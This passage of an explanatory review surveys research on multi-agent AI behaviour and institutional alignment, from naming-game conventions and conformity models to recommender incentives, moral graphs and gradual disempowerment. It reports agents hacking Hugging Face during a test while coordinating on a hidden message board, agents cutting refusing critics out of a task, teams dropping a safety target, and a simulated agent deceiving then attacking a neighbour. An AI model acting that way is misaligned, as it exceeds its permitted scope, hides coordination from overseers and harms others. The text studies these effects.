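Agents can shift one another's judgments even when they don't divide up a task. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Copies of the same model judged such acts more acceptable after discussing them in pairs or threes than when they answered alone, though GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three. Judgments did not change significantly for dilemmas in which the harm was less direct,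 such as flipping a switch. Whether such a shift counts as misalignment depends on the standard. A utilitarian might consider it an improvement, but a hospital that had approved a model based on its individual answers would get different judgments from a group of copies.

Models also differ in how easily other agents sway them. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models about a simulated consensus among other AI systems on a wrong answer. With two simulated peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 100% to 43%. It sometimes reasoned correctly but still gave the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave in to the consensus. Sonnet 4.6 also had almost no gap in the sepsis task, but it lost 14 points in the news task, so resisting pressure from peers doesn't protect a model from the effects of dividing up work.

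Groups can also make answers safer. In *RedDebate* (2025), several agents answer the same dangerous question and then debate their answers. They are more likely to replace an unsafe answer with a safer one when their first answers differ a lot. Every debater sees the whole question, and criticizing the others is part of its job. In the consultancy, by contrast, most agents saw only their part of the problem, and they could leave a critic off their emails.

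### A new goal or a missing constraint

These results could mean that the organizations have an emergent goal, such as profit above all else. A simpler explanation is that they pursue the goal they were given and lose track of the limits on it.

In the sepsis task, the goal the teams were given explains much of the result. A treated patient costs $4,000 and a discharged patient costs $500, so treating *n* of the 100 test patients gives an average cost of 500 + 35*n* dollars. Catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases costs at least $1,445 per patient. A team that stays under $1,000 can treat only 14 patients, so it catches half of the cases at best. The Mythos Preview teams averaged 59 points below single agents, so they can't have caught more than about 41% on average. We would expect roughly this from a team that took the budget seriously and didn't consider the safety target its responsibility.

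The news run with the reversed ranking doesn't fit a goal of maximizing views. In the test data used by Srinivasan and colleagues, the 50 most viewed articles have 4.3 million views, and 72% of them are misinformation. The team's list had fewer views (4.1 million) and more misinformation (88%).

The best evidence for an emergent goal is that when some of the consultancy's agents refused to contribute, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal. But each of those agents had instructions to help produce a proposal, so the goal of finishing it wasn't new. The safety and ethics leads also count against an emergent goal. If a team were trying to maximize profit, we might expect the other agents to resist the lead or undo its changes. Instead, one agent with enough authority often changed the outcome.

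In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses the same question about a real case from 2026, in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson suggests that contact with the group may have made each agent worse, or that we could see the group itself as an agent less aligned than its members. Here too, the group wanted something its members already wanted, which was the answers to the test. OpenAI had weakened the models' tendency to refuse such tasks, so we can't tell how much of the behavior came from the group.

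A team's priorities can still be emergent in one sense. Let λ be the amount an agent would pay to avoid missing one case of sepsis. Treating a patient costs $3,500 more than discharging them, so the agent should treat anyone whose probability of sepsis is above 3,500/λ. That threshold is 1% if λ is $350,000 and 50% if λ is $7,000. A single agent might behave as though λ were high while a team of identical agents behaves as though it were low. The low value would then predict the team's decisions, but not the decisions any member would make alone.

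Researchers could check whether a team has a stable λ by changing the price of treatment in the manager's instructions. If the team weighs money against lives, however badly, it would treat fewer patients when treatment became more expensive and more when it became cheaper. If it has merely lost a constraint, the number it treats would change only if the manager passed the new price on to the coder who sets the threshold.

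## Populations of AI agents that reach agreement unprompted

The consultancy and the software team each had a job to finish, but AI agents can also settle into a common way of behaving when nobody has given the group a goal. In some countries, likewise, nearly everyone greets strangers by shaking hands rather than bowing. People follow this custom because each gains from doing what the other expects, even though no authority chose it.

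### The naming game

Researchers study how such habits form with the naming game. In each turn, a computer picks two members of a population at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language-model agents play this game for 100 points per match and a loss of 50 per mismatch. Each agent saw a record of its last five turns. Its instructions didn't mention a population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group.

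In the main experiment, 24 agents chose among ten letters. Their choices rarely matched at first, but then one letter became dominant. With three of the four models, the whole population was using it by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose among 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, even though any of them would have worked equally well. For the Llama 3 and 3.1 models, this is partly because agents already favored certain letters on their first turn. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had no significant preference when tested alone, yet their groups still favored certain letters.

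### How two unbiased agents come to favor one name

The source of this preference is easier to see with only two letters. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, not significantly different from half. After that, they nearly always kept a letter that had just worked and dropped one that had just failed.

Suppose agent A starts with Q and agent B starts with M. Both lose points, so each copies the other. Now A says M and B says Q, and they fail again. If all agents copied their partners after every failure, the number of agents using each letter would never change, because each failure would only swap the two letters.

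The deadlock breaks because of how the model reacts to two failures in a row. In Ashery and colleagues' measurements, A, which has tried Q and then M, says M next with probability 0.549, and B, which has tried M and then Q, says M with probability 0.848. These probabilities would add up to 1 if the model treated the two letters alike, but it favors M. A and B agree on M about 47% of the time (0.549 × 0.848) and on Q about 7% of the time (0.451 × 0.152).

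Once an agent has matched on M, it will probably say M to its next partner, who may then copy it. Agents change partners in the real game, but an agent's record doesn't show who its partners were, so the changes don't affect how it reacts. The bias toward M comes from how the model reacts to particular histories, so a test that gives it no history can't detect the bias.

### Larger groups and more predictable results

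Much of the same team then studied how group size affects this bias in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, such as "straight" and "gay", and tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five turns can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing each word after every history, then used the resulting table to simulate the agents' choices. This let them study populations far larger than they could run on the models directly, and the simulations closely matched direct runs.

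In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' preferences in three ways:

- It amplified them. GPT-4o and Llama agents tended to prefer "Mexican" to "American", and their groups settled on "Mexican" more often than the individual preference would suggest.
- It created them. Agents running on the same two models had no preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favored "African".
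- It reversed them. The agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups favored "gay".

Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", even though individual agents' preferences between the two words were nearly the same across models.

Group size mattered a great deal. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", Flint and colleagues report how often the groups that reached agreement chose "African":

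| Number of agents | Groups that chose "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The effect of adding agents shrinks as the group grows. Going from 3 agents to 10 adds 12 percentage points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 2. In a small group, a word that gets a lucky start can spread to everyone before the model's bias has much effect. Luck matters less in a large group, just as it does over many coin tosses. If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, heads will be the majority in about 57% of sets of 3 tosses, 84% of sets of 101 and more than 99.9% of sets of 1,001.

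The coin comparison can't explain the reversals, though, because more tosses only make the favored side more likely to win. The standard mathematical model of the naming game has the same limitation because it gives each agent a fixed bias, so it predicts amplification but not the other two effects. Language-model agents can reverse a preference because their choices depend on their past interactions, which group size affects. Llama groups, for example, reversed the preference for "straight" only when they had at least six members.

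The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents (Llama, "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen, "Black" and "White"). For two word pairs, Llama populations above a certain size often failed to agree at all. A developer who tests 24 agents therefore can't assume that 1,000 will behave the same way. When the researchers had agents give short reasons for their choices, groups still developed new biases that grew with size, but the researchers haven't yet established whether reversals also occur in this version.

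### Agreement without a reward

Agents in the naming game earn points for matching. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024 preprint; revised version published in *Science Advances*, 2026) removed that incentive. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others, described as its friends, with the letter each supported, and had to reply with the letter it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and were not told to agree. In groups of 50 that started evenly split, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents became unanimous in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did.

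De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly agents conform. Let *m* be the number of agents supporting the first letter minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first letter is close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with one another. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, is 0 for an agent that chooses at random and larger for one that conforms more.

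Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first letter, so *m* = 0.2. If β is 3, the next agent has a 77% chance of joining them, and the majority will probably grow. If β is 1, the chance is just under 60%, about the same as if the agent had copied a random member of the group, so the majority has no tendency to grow. If β is below 1, the majority tends to shrink.

Unanimity requires a larger β, because even an agent that sees everyone else agree will sometimes dissent, with probability 1/(1 + *e*^2β). If β is 2, this is about 1.8%. A group of 50 then has about one dissenter at any time, and will soon have none. A group of 1,000 has about 18 and would take impractically long to reach unanimity. In general, β has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

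For most models, β also falls as the group grows. The critical group size is the point at which β becomes too small for unanimity. The 2025 version of the preprint gives these estimates:

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 |

The critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

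De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships and that informal human groups become unstable above roughly that size. By this comparison, the best models coordinate in larger groups than people do, but the researchers didn't give people the same task. Maintaining 200 relationships takes years of effort, whereas an agent only has to read a list and pick a letter. A person who saw that 600 of 1,000 others had chosen one letter could easily choose it too.

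De Marzo called majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself" in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested a slightly harder task, in which agents exchanged messages to agree on a number and none of them cared which number it was. The agents often failed even when none of them was trying to disrupt the process, and larger groups did worse. When they failed, it was mostly because they ran out of time or stopped getting closer to agreement.

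De Marzo and colleagues' experiment and the naming game measured different things, so larger groups could be less able to agree in the first but more predictable in the second. The first tested whether a group becomes unanimous about letters after the researchers have removed any bias between them. The naming game tested which of two words wins when there may be a bias. Flint and colleagues also point out that their agents knew only about their own recent turns, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw everyone's choices.

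Neither experiment put agents in a social network, where each would interact only with its neighbors. Itkin (2026) argues in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* that when all agents react to one number describing the whole population, replacing each of them with a simple average agent gives better predictions as the population grows. If agents react to their neighbors instead, the predictions may not improve and can even get worse.

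### Groups that settle on the less popular side

Agents that follow a majority about meaningless letters might also do so on subjects where they have a preference. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, which shares its lead author with the study of letters, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. The formula now needs a second number, *h*, for the agent's bias toward the first opinion:

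*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Suppose β = 2 and the bias toward the first opinion is *h* = 0.2. An agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 4% of the time when everyone else holds the second. If all the agents in a large group start with the second opinion and keep updating together, the share holding the first opinion levels off at about 6%. With a stronger bias of *h* = 0.5, that share rises from 0 to 12%, then 26%, 52% and 90% over successive updates, so most of the group switches. For β = 2, a group that starts with the second opinion makes this switch only if the bias is above about 0.27.

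In experiments, groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents always came to support renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever their initial split. Groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" settled on the first, but when 90% of the agents started with the second, almost every group stayed with it. The researchers calculated that a group could get stuck in this way, keeping its initial majority opinion even though an even split would lead to the other one, on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for a GPT model. On these pairs, temporarily adding agents with fixed opinions can also switch the group to the other opinion, which it keeps after those agents leave.

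### A community whose values researchers changed

The models in these experiments kept the preferences they got from training. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead changed agents' values deliberately and observed what happened to a simulated community. Twenty-five GPT-4o agents worked in three factories and divided each factory's output equally among its workers. An agent that couldn't consume about one unit of resources a day dropped out of the simulation. At the start, the factories could produce 25 units a day only at full efficiency, which they could never quite reach, so the community couldn't support everyone for long. Agents could send messages, give resources away, look for better workplaces or attack one another.

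The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one value at a time from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. When they weakened benevolence in every agent, the population quickly collapsed. When they varied the share of agents with weakened benevolence, survival changed abruptly at around a quarter. In one case, an agent picked out a weaker neighbor, sent it misleading messages to lower its guard, and then attacked.

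GPT-5 labeled instances of betrayal, deception, power-seeking and four other behaviors in the logs. Zhang and colleagues then correlated the frequency of each behavior with the value settings. Strengthening the value Schwartz calls power was correlated with more betrayal and deception (0.87 for both), but also with more cooperation (0.67). Weakening power made the community more likely to collapse. Strengthening benevolence made agents more sycophantic (0.79).

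This is good evidence that the values of members affect what happens to a group, but weak evidence that groups develop bad goals of their own. The researchers supplied the values, gave agents the option to attack and made resources scarce. They acknowledge that a shortage makes cooperative values unusually important, and that GPT-5 may share biases with the agents whose behavior it labels. The abrupt change at a quarter of the population is more of a group effect, because testing a single agent couldn't reveal it.

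### What "misaligned" means in these studies

These studies judge misalignment by different standards. Flint and colleagues call a group misaligned when its choice diverges from its members' initial preferences. They say this doesn't directly correspond to misalignment with human values. A group that overturned a prejudice shared by all its members would be misaligned in their sense, but most people would consider the change an improvement. A group whose members all began with the same harmful preference and kept it would count as aligned.

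*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* compares a group's final opinion with the one it reaches from an even split. The comparison works equally well for pairs such as "cats" and "dogs" or "tea" and "coffee", where neither answer is wrong. The paper also warns that a group pushed to the opposite opinion would deviate from human values. That is true only if the model's original preference was the better one, which someone has to establish separately for each pair. There is outside evidence on whether to believe in climate change, but people reasonably disagree about mandatory voting, another of the pairs.

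Zhang and colleagues use Schwartz's list of human values as their standard, and it includes power and tradition as well as benevolence. Weakening tradition made the community more stable, so an agent can become less aligned with one human value while becoming more useful to its community. We would have to decide which values these agents should have had, and how strongly, before we could say whether they were misaligned.

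### Whether a convention is a goal

A population that has settled on M will probably go on using it. We could predict this by saying that the population wants to use M, or just from each agent's habit of keeping a name that has just worked. Similarly, each person's wish to stay dry is enough to explain why Searle's crowd runs from the rain. Flint and colleagues' simulated agents also follow fixed tables, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a group whose members have fixed policies can't be a non-trivial agent.

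Resistance to change isn't enough to make a convention a goal either, since a compass needle also resists being turned and has no goal. Ashery and colleagues measured how strongly conventions resist change by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

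Researchers could get better evidence by doubling the reward for matching on Q in a population that uses M. The agents might keep using M only because none of them can gain by switching alone, like the two departments that use an old file format. Researchers could then let one agent send everyone a message proposing a switch. If the population moved to Q, it had been pursuing points all along. If it understood the proposal and still gave up points to keep M, that would be some evidence that using M had become a goal.

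The evidence would be stronger if the population could protect M in several ways. Researchers could let agents choose their partners, send warnings and take points from one another, then introduce a few agents that use Q. If the others avoided the newcomers even when this left them worse off, and started to warn them or take their points once they could no longer choose partners, the group would be restoring its convention by whatever means it had left. In the naming-game experiments so far, agents could only choose a word and, in one version, give a short reason for the choice, so the experiments can't show whether a group would defend its convention in these ways.

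## A recommender system, its company and its market

Somebody has chosen nearly every target in a company, unlike the words that agents settled on in the naming game, which nobody chose. Even so, the company can end up pursuing something that its customers never wanted and few of its employees care about.

Suppose Maya opens a social app because she wants to feel closer to her friends. The app's recommender system, which chooses the posts she sees, can show her news from her friends or arguments between strangers. If it shows her the news, she writes to a friend and closes the app after 10 minutes. If it shows her the arguments, she scrolls for 40 minutes and goes to bed annoyed. The engineers have no measure of closeness, so they trained the system to maximize the time people spend on the app, and it shows her the arguments. The managers watch daily active users, the number of people who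 open the app each day, and Maya counts as one either way. If the app shows an ad every two minutes and advertisers pay half a cent for each, her visit earns 10 cents with the arguments and 2.5 cents with her friends' news. Investors look at quarterly revenue, which is higher with the arguments.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this chain, from connection to engagement to daily active users to revenue, as its main example of how institutions lose track of what people want. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, a summary for general readers, adds that oversight bodies mostly get takedown requests and compliance reports, which contain no more information about Maya's wish than the revenue figures do.

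The feed can make Maya lonely without anyone in this chain wanting that. Each number is a reasonable stand-in for the one before it, since people tend to spend more time on an app they like. But when engineers optimize the stand-in, they get more of the cases where it differs from the original goal. An observer will predict the feed correctly by assuming that the company wants revenue, but not by assuming that it wants people to feel connected.

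### Aligned with the operator or with everyone

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two senses in which such a system can be aligned. Direct alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. Social alignment means that its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

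In one example from the literature, Mark builds a recommender system to maximize engagement and finds that it increases political polarization. If this dismays him, the failure is one of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind and changes nothing, the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. The program and its effects could be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell which failure had occurred by studying the program alone. Better engineering would address the first failure. To address the second, Mark would need a reason to care about polarization, such as a law or a tax.

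The difference is externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. Korinek and Balwit don't want to eliminate all externalities. A system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having if it creates enough value, provided that someone has counted the lost jobs as a harm.

Ideally, society would rank every possible outcome and operate the system itself. Since Arrow's theorem rules out any generally satisfactory way to compile such a ranking, Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial one. Nearly everyone might agree that a feed shouldn't push videos about self-harm to teenagers, but people might disagree about whether it should include political views that its users dislike. A system is socially aligned if it never goes against the rankings on which people broadly agree. This standard is weaker for larger groups, because they agree on less. It also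 allows some harm. A company's AI that wins customers from a rival hurts the rival, but it can still be socially aligned at the national level because most countries accept competition.

Governments have mostly imposed rules on operators and left them to control their systems. Korinek and Balwit think rules should increasingly apply to the AI systems directly. One reason is that officials can test a lending algorithm for bias more easily than they can test hundreds of loan officers who each decide case by case. Such a rule would also constrain Mark whether or not he shared its aims.

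Maya's own loss is harder to classify. She isn't the operator, so her disappointment falls under social alignment. But she agreed to use the app, and she came back the next day. Anyone who infers her preferences from her behavior will conclude that she likes the arguments.

### What preferences and plain text leave out

Edelman and colleagues call their remedy full-stack alignment. The "stack" runs from individual users through AI systems and companies to markets and governments, and the remedy aims to align AI systems and institutions together with what people value. Aligning only one wouldn't help Maya for long, because a recommender system that served her wish would cost an advertising company money, and the company would have a reason to replace it.

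They blame today's failures on three things. Incentives at one level distort values at another, as happens to Maya. People also have trouble discovering and expressing the goals they share. For example, when politicians judge schools by test scores, parents and voters argue about how to raise the scores, and hardly anyone discusses whether the schools produce creative citizens. Finally, correction is slow, because legislators can take years to respond to products that change every few weeks.

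Edelman and colleagues think all of this persists partly because of how designers write down what people care about. Economists and many AI developers use preferences, which record that Maya chose the arguments but not whether she enjoyed them or couldn't stop. Preferences also leave out the reasons for people's views. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite. With only these rankings, an algorithm can count the people in each group, but it can't weigh the argument that free speech helps people find the truth against the argument that some speech threatens people's dignity and safety. Preferences leave out social meaning too. Someone who bows in greeting usually does so because that is how people show respect in that setting, not to gain a benefit.

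Some economists already discard choices that people made under the influence of addiction or ignorance. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to discard requires a view of what is good for people, which preferences don't supply. A defender of preferences could accept this and add judgments about what is good case by case. The dispute would then be about whether to add these judgments as needed or build them in from the start, a smaller disagreement than the paper's talk of a new paradigm suggests.

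The other common method is to write values in ordinary language, as developers do in behavior specifications. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could mean giving the answers so that the student passes, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. A developer who patches the instruction by adding "but be safe" may find that the model now refuses every medical question. Text from the public can also contain slogans such as "Family Values", which might stand for a considered view about child welfare or for loyalty to a political party.

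This criticism is most convincing when the text is a short list of principles. A longer document, such as Claude's rewritten constitution, can give reasons and explain which principle should take priority when two conflict, but it still can't guarantee that a model will interpret it the same way every time.

Edelman and colleagues propose replacing both methods with "thick models of value". The term echoes anthropology, where a thick description of a wink includes the joke it was part of, not just the moving eyelid. A thick model has to separate values from cravings, fads and social pressure, so that compulsive scrolling doesn't count as connection. It also has to represent things people value together, such as trust within a community, and include enough of the reasons behind a value for people or machines to apply it in new situations.

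Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves writers free to choose what to say. A designer could accept as values only what people consider part of living well, or accept only norms that a community actually practices. The designer could also ask what purpose a value serves, or require a new value to improve on an old one. For example, a person torn between honesty and tact may come to see both as ways of respecting the listener, and respect then helps explain when each should come first.

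### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, three of the same researchers, had already built something similar in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might want one that is open and that is quiet enough for a real conversation. Being open is only a means to having dinner, but the conversation is part of what the person values in the friendship.

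Their method begins with a question someone might ask a chatbot. In the trial, participants could choose a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, a question from a parent whose 10-year-old won't do homework, or a request to describe the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its answer. If the participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the slogan protected or asked about a time the participant had acted on it. It then wrote a "values card", which the participant could edit, with a title, a summary and a list of things to pay attention to.

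Each participant then read three short stories written by GPT-4, each about a person who moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The values and arrows make up the moral graph.

To find the best values in the graph, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders invented to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that ranks highly. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, A wiser than C, and D wiser than A. A has two arrows pointing to it and D has only one, but D ranks first because its arrow comes from A.

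The trial involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes. About 97% of them ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. These were the main results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants who felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Participants who thought their value had a fair place in the graph | 89% |
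| Participants who gained respect for the others | 75.2% |
| Participants who learned something about others' values | 70.3% |

According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, 71% also said the process had clarified their thinking. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two exercises on Polis with similar samples, one of which repeated the study behind Collective Constitutional AI. The moral graph did better on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy.

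The researchers also looked for signs that the method finds expertise. In 60 of the interviews, the participant had had or considered an abortion, and these participants most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers counted more of the comparisons, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question, and only 22% of those 60 interviews produced it.

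Participants endorsed cards that people had written for a different question about as often (38.3% of the time) as cards written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards were agreeable enough to suit almost any question.

GPT-4's role is a bigger concern. It wrote the cards, and the researchers had it write stories in which the change of value looked like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. One could test this by writing an equally good story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction, and seeing how many participants endorse that too. A language model also has to interpret the text of the cards, so they reduce ambiguity but don't remove it.

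The 2024 paper does not train a model on the graph. According to *Wise AI*, Klingefjord later raised $5,550 to fine-tune an open model using synthetic data, and has marked that project complete. But in 2025 Edelman and colleagues still described thick models as "mostly theoretical", with few implementations. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that auditors test whether a model genuinely upholds such values, and calls this a complex measurement problem. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context* estimates that the equivalent of five full-time researchers work in this area.

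### Paying an app for what its users value

Edelman and colleagues describe five applications, of which a market intermediary would help Maya most directly. This is an AI-run organization that represents a large group of consumers. It finds out what they value, measures how much of it each supplier provides, and pays the supplier accordingly.

Suppose Maya's app has 10,000 users who each visit 30 times a month. At the earlier rates, a feed of arguments brings in $30,000 a month from ads and a feed of friends' news brings in $7,500. The intermediary finds that 60% of users feel closer to their friends with the friends' news and 20% do with the arguments. It offers the company *b* dollars a month for each user who feels closer. The company's monthly income is then:

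Friends' news: 7,500 + 6,000*b*

Arguments: 30,000 + 2,000*b*

The friends' news earns the company more once *b* is above about $5.63. At that price, the users have to contribute about $3.38 a month each. The company still cares only about money, but its most profitable feed is now the one Maya wanted.

Maya couldn't arrange this alone, because no company would change its feed for one user's $3.38. Edelman and colleagues expect AI to make such contracts possible by assessing outcomes that used to be too expensive to measure, and by negotiating for thousands of scattered customers together. The thick model specifies what to measure. If the intermediary paid for "satisfaction", the company could go back to showing her whatever she finds hard to put down.

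The arrangement depends on accurate measurement. Suppose the company adds a cheerful message telling users how many people they have connected with, and this raises the share who report feeling closer from 20% to 60% even when they see only arguments. The intermediary would then pay the same for both feeds, and the feed of arguments would again earn more because of the ads. A reader of the Meaning Alignment Institute's proposal raised a similar objection, citing a 2025 study by the research organization METR in which programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. Those programmers had no reason to exaggerate the tools' benefits, so even honest users can mislead an intermediary.

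The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* announced a pilot with 200 people for the summer of 2025. That August, the institute was looking for people to test a social app for this research.

The other four applications are less detailed. An AI assistant might ask what a user means by wanting to be healthy, and learn that she wants to enjoy being active rather than to live as long as possible. An AI moderator might notice that members of a minority use a slur among themselves as a sign of identity, and stop banning them for it. AI negotiators might commit to shared values and offer only deals they could justify to everyone involved. AI representatives might object on residents' behalf when a company's AI obtains building permits faster than the residents could organize.

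### Who decides what counts as a value

All of these applications need someone to decide what a value is. Edelman and colleagues say they specify only the form of values and leave the content to the people concerned, but a rule about form can also exclude content. They report that some participants who wanted the chatbot to tell the girl considering an abortion "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up with considerations such as whether she could consult a trusted mentor. Those considerations may be a good guide for a chatbot talking to a frightened teenager, but they leave out the belief that abortion is wrong, which for many of these people isn't a slogan standing in for a deeper value.

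Klingefjord and colleagues found no correlation between how ideological a participant's first answer seemed and whether the participant later felt the process had captured what they cared about, which is some evidence for their approach. But a person may be happy for a chatbot to suggest a mentor and still want the law to forbid abortion. A government that used a moral graph to set policy would also have to ask about the law, and the original disagreement would probably return. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts are about power and that no value would reconcile the two sides. For those, they suggest separate models or an ordinary vote.

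*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats choosing whose values count as a permanent task of government, in which institutions can manage misalignment but never eliminate it. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) recommends examining both a model's values and the organizational decisions that shape them. For a moral graph, this would include examining who wrote the interviewer's instructions and who defined "wiser".

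### Institutions that no longer need people

Maya's app earns nothing without users, so however badly it serves her, it has to keep her willing to come back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a similar constraint protects people throughout society. People steer economies, cultures and states on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. But these systems also serve people because they depend on them, as Kulveit had already argued about companies and states. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI ends it, people would also lose much of their ability to steer these systems on purpose, since a strike achieves nothing when nobody needs the workers.

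This can happen even if every AI system is directly aligned with the company or ministry that operates it, and none seeks power or disobeys.

Most people can buy things because they earn wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US national income has gone to labor for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies mostly compete to supply what people want. Once AI can do a job, a company that keeps people in it risks losing to one that uses AI. A company can copy software in moments but needs years to train an expert, and it pays payroll taxes only on people. Students and employers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, so AI replaces workers sooner.

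People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose they now direct 70 of every 100 units of spending. If the economy grows tenfold while their spending only doubles, they direct 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs. For example, if companies run by AI bid up the prices of land and energy threefold, a doubled income buys a third less of both.

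Culture, too, has always needed people to spread it, which limited how harmful ideas, habits and stories could become before the communities that held them failed. AI systems can now write, recommend and consume culture themselves, and an idea can spread well among them without being good for anyone. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless case in Sydney, the Bing chatbot's wayward persona. People posted their conversations with it, later models trained on the posts, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in a model from another company. The researchers also worry that societies, which took decades to learn to resist spam and online propaganda, may have much less time to learn to resist persuasive AI companions.

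States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government cares only about its budget. If it spends $1 billion on schools and this raises future wages by $5 billion, a 30% tax on those wages brings in $1.5 billion, so it builds the schools. If AI does so much of the work that the same schools raise wages by only $2 billion, the tax brings in $0.6 billion, less than the schools cost, so the government stops building them. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a cruel rule leniently. A government that automated these jobs would lose this check on its power, and better surveillance would help it stop protests before they started. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws that few people could understand.

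Whether or not companies and states are agents in the strict sense, their goals may not drift in these cases. The government's goal in the example was always revenue. It built schools because educated workers paid more tax, and it stopped when that was no longer true. But goals can change when the members do. Employees and officials bring their own scruples to work, and the AI systems that replaced them might have only those that somebody thought to specify. Citizens need to change an institution's incentives, perhaps through taxes, if its goal has stayed the same. If it has lost the people whose scruples restrained it, citizens need to keep people in certain posts or build those scruples into the AI systems.

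The oil-rich countries that Kulveit and colleagues use as a comparison are limited evidence of what happens when a state needs hardly anyone, because their governments still need human soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for early signs, such as the share of GDP produced by AI and the share of major corporate decisions made by AI.

### How one system's failure spreads to the others

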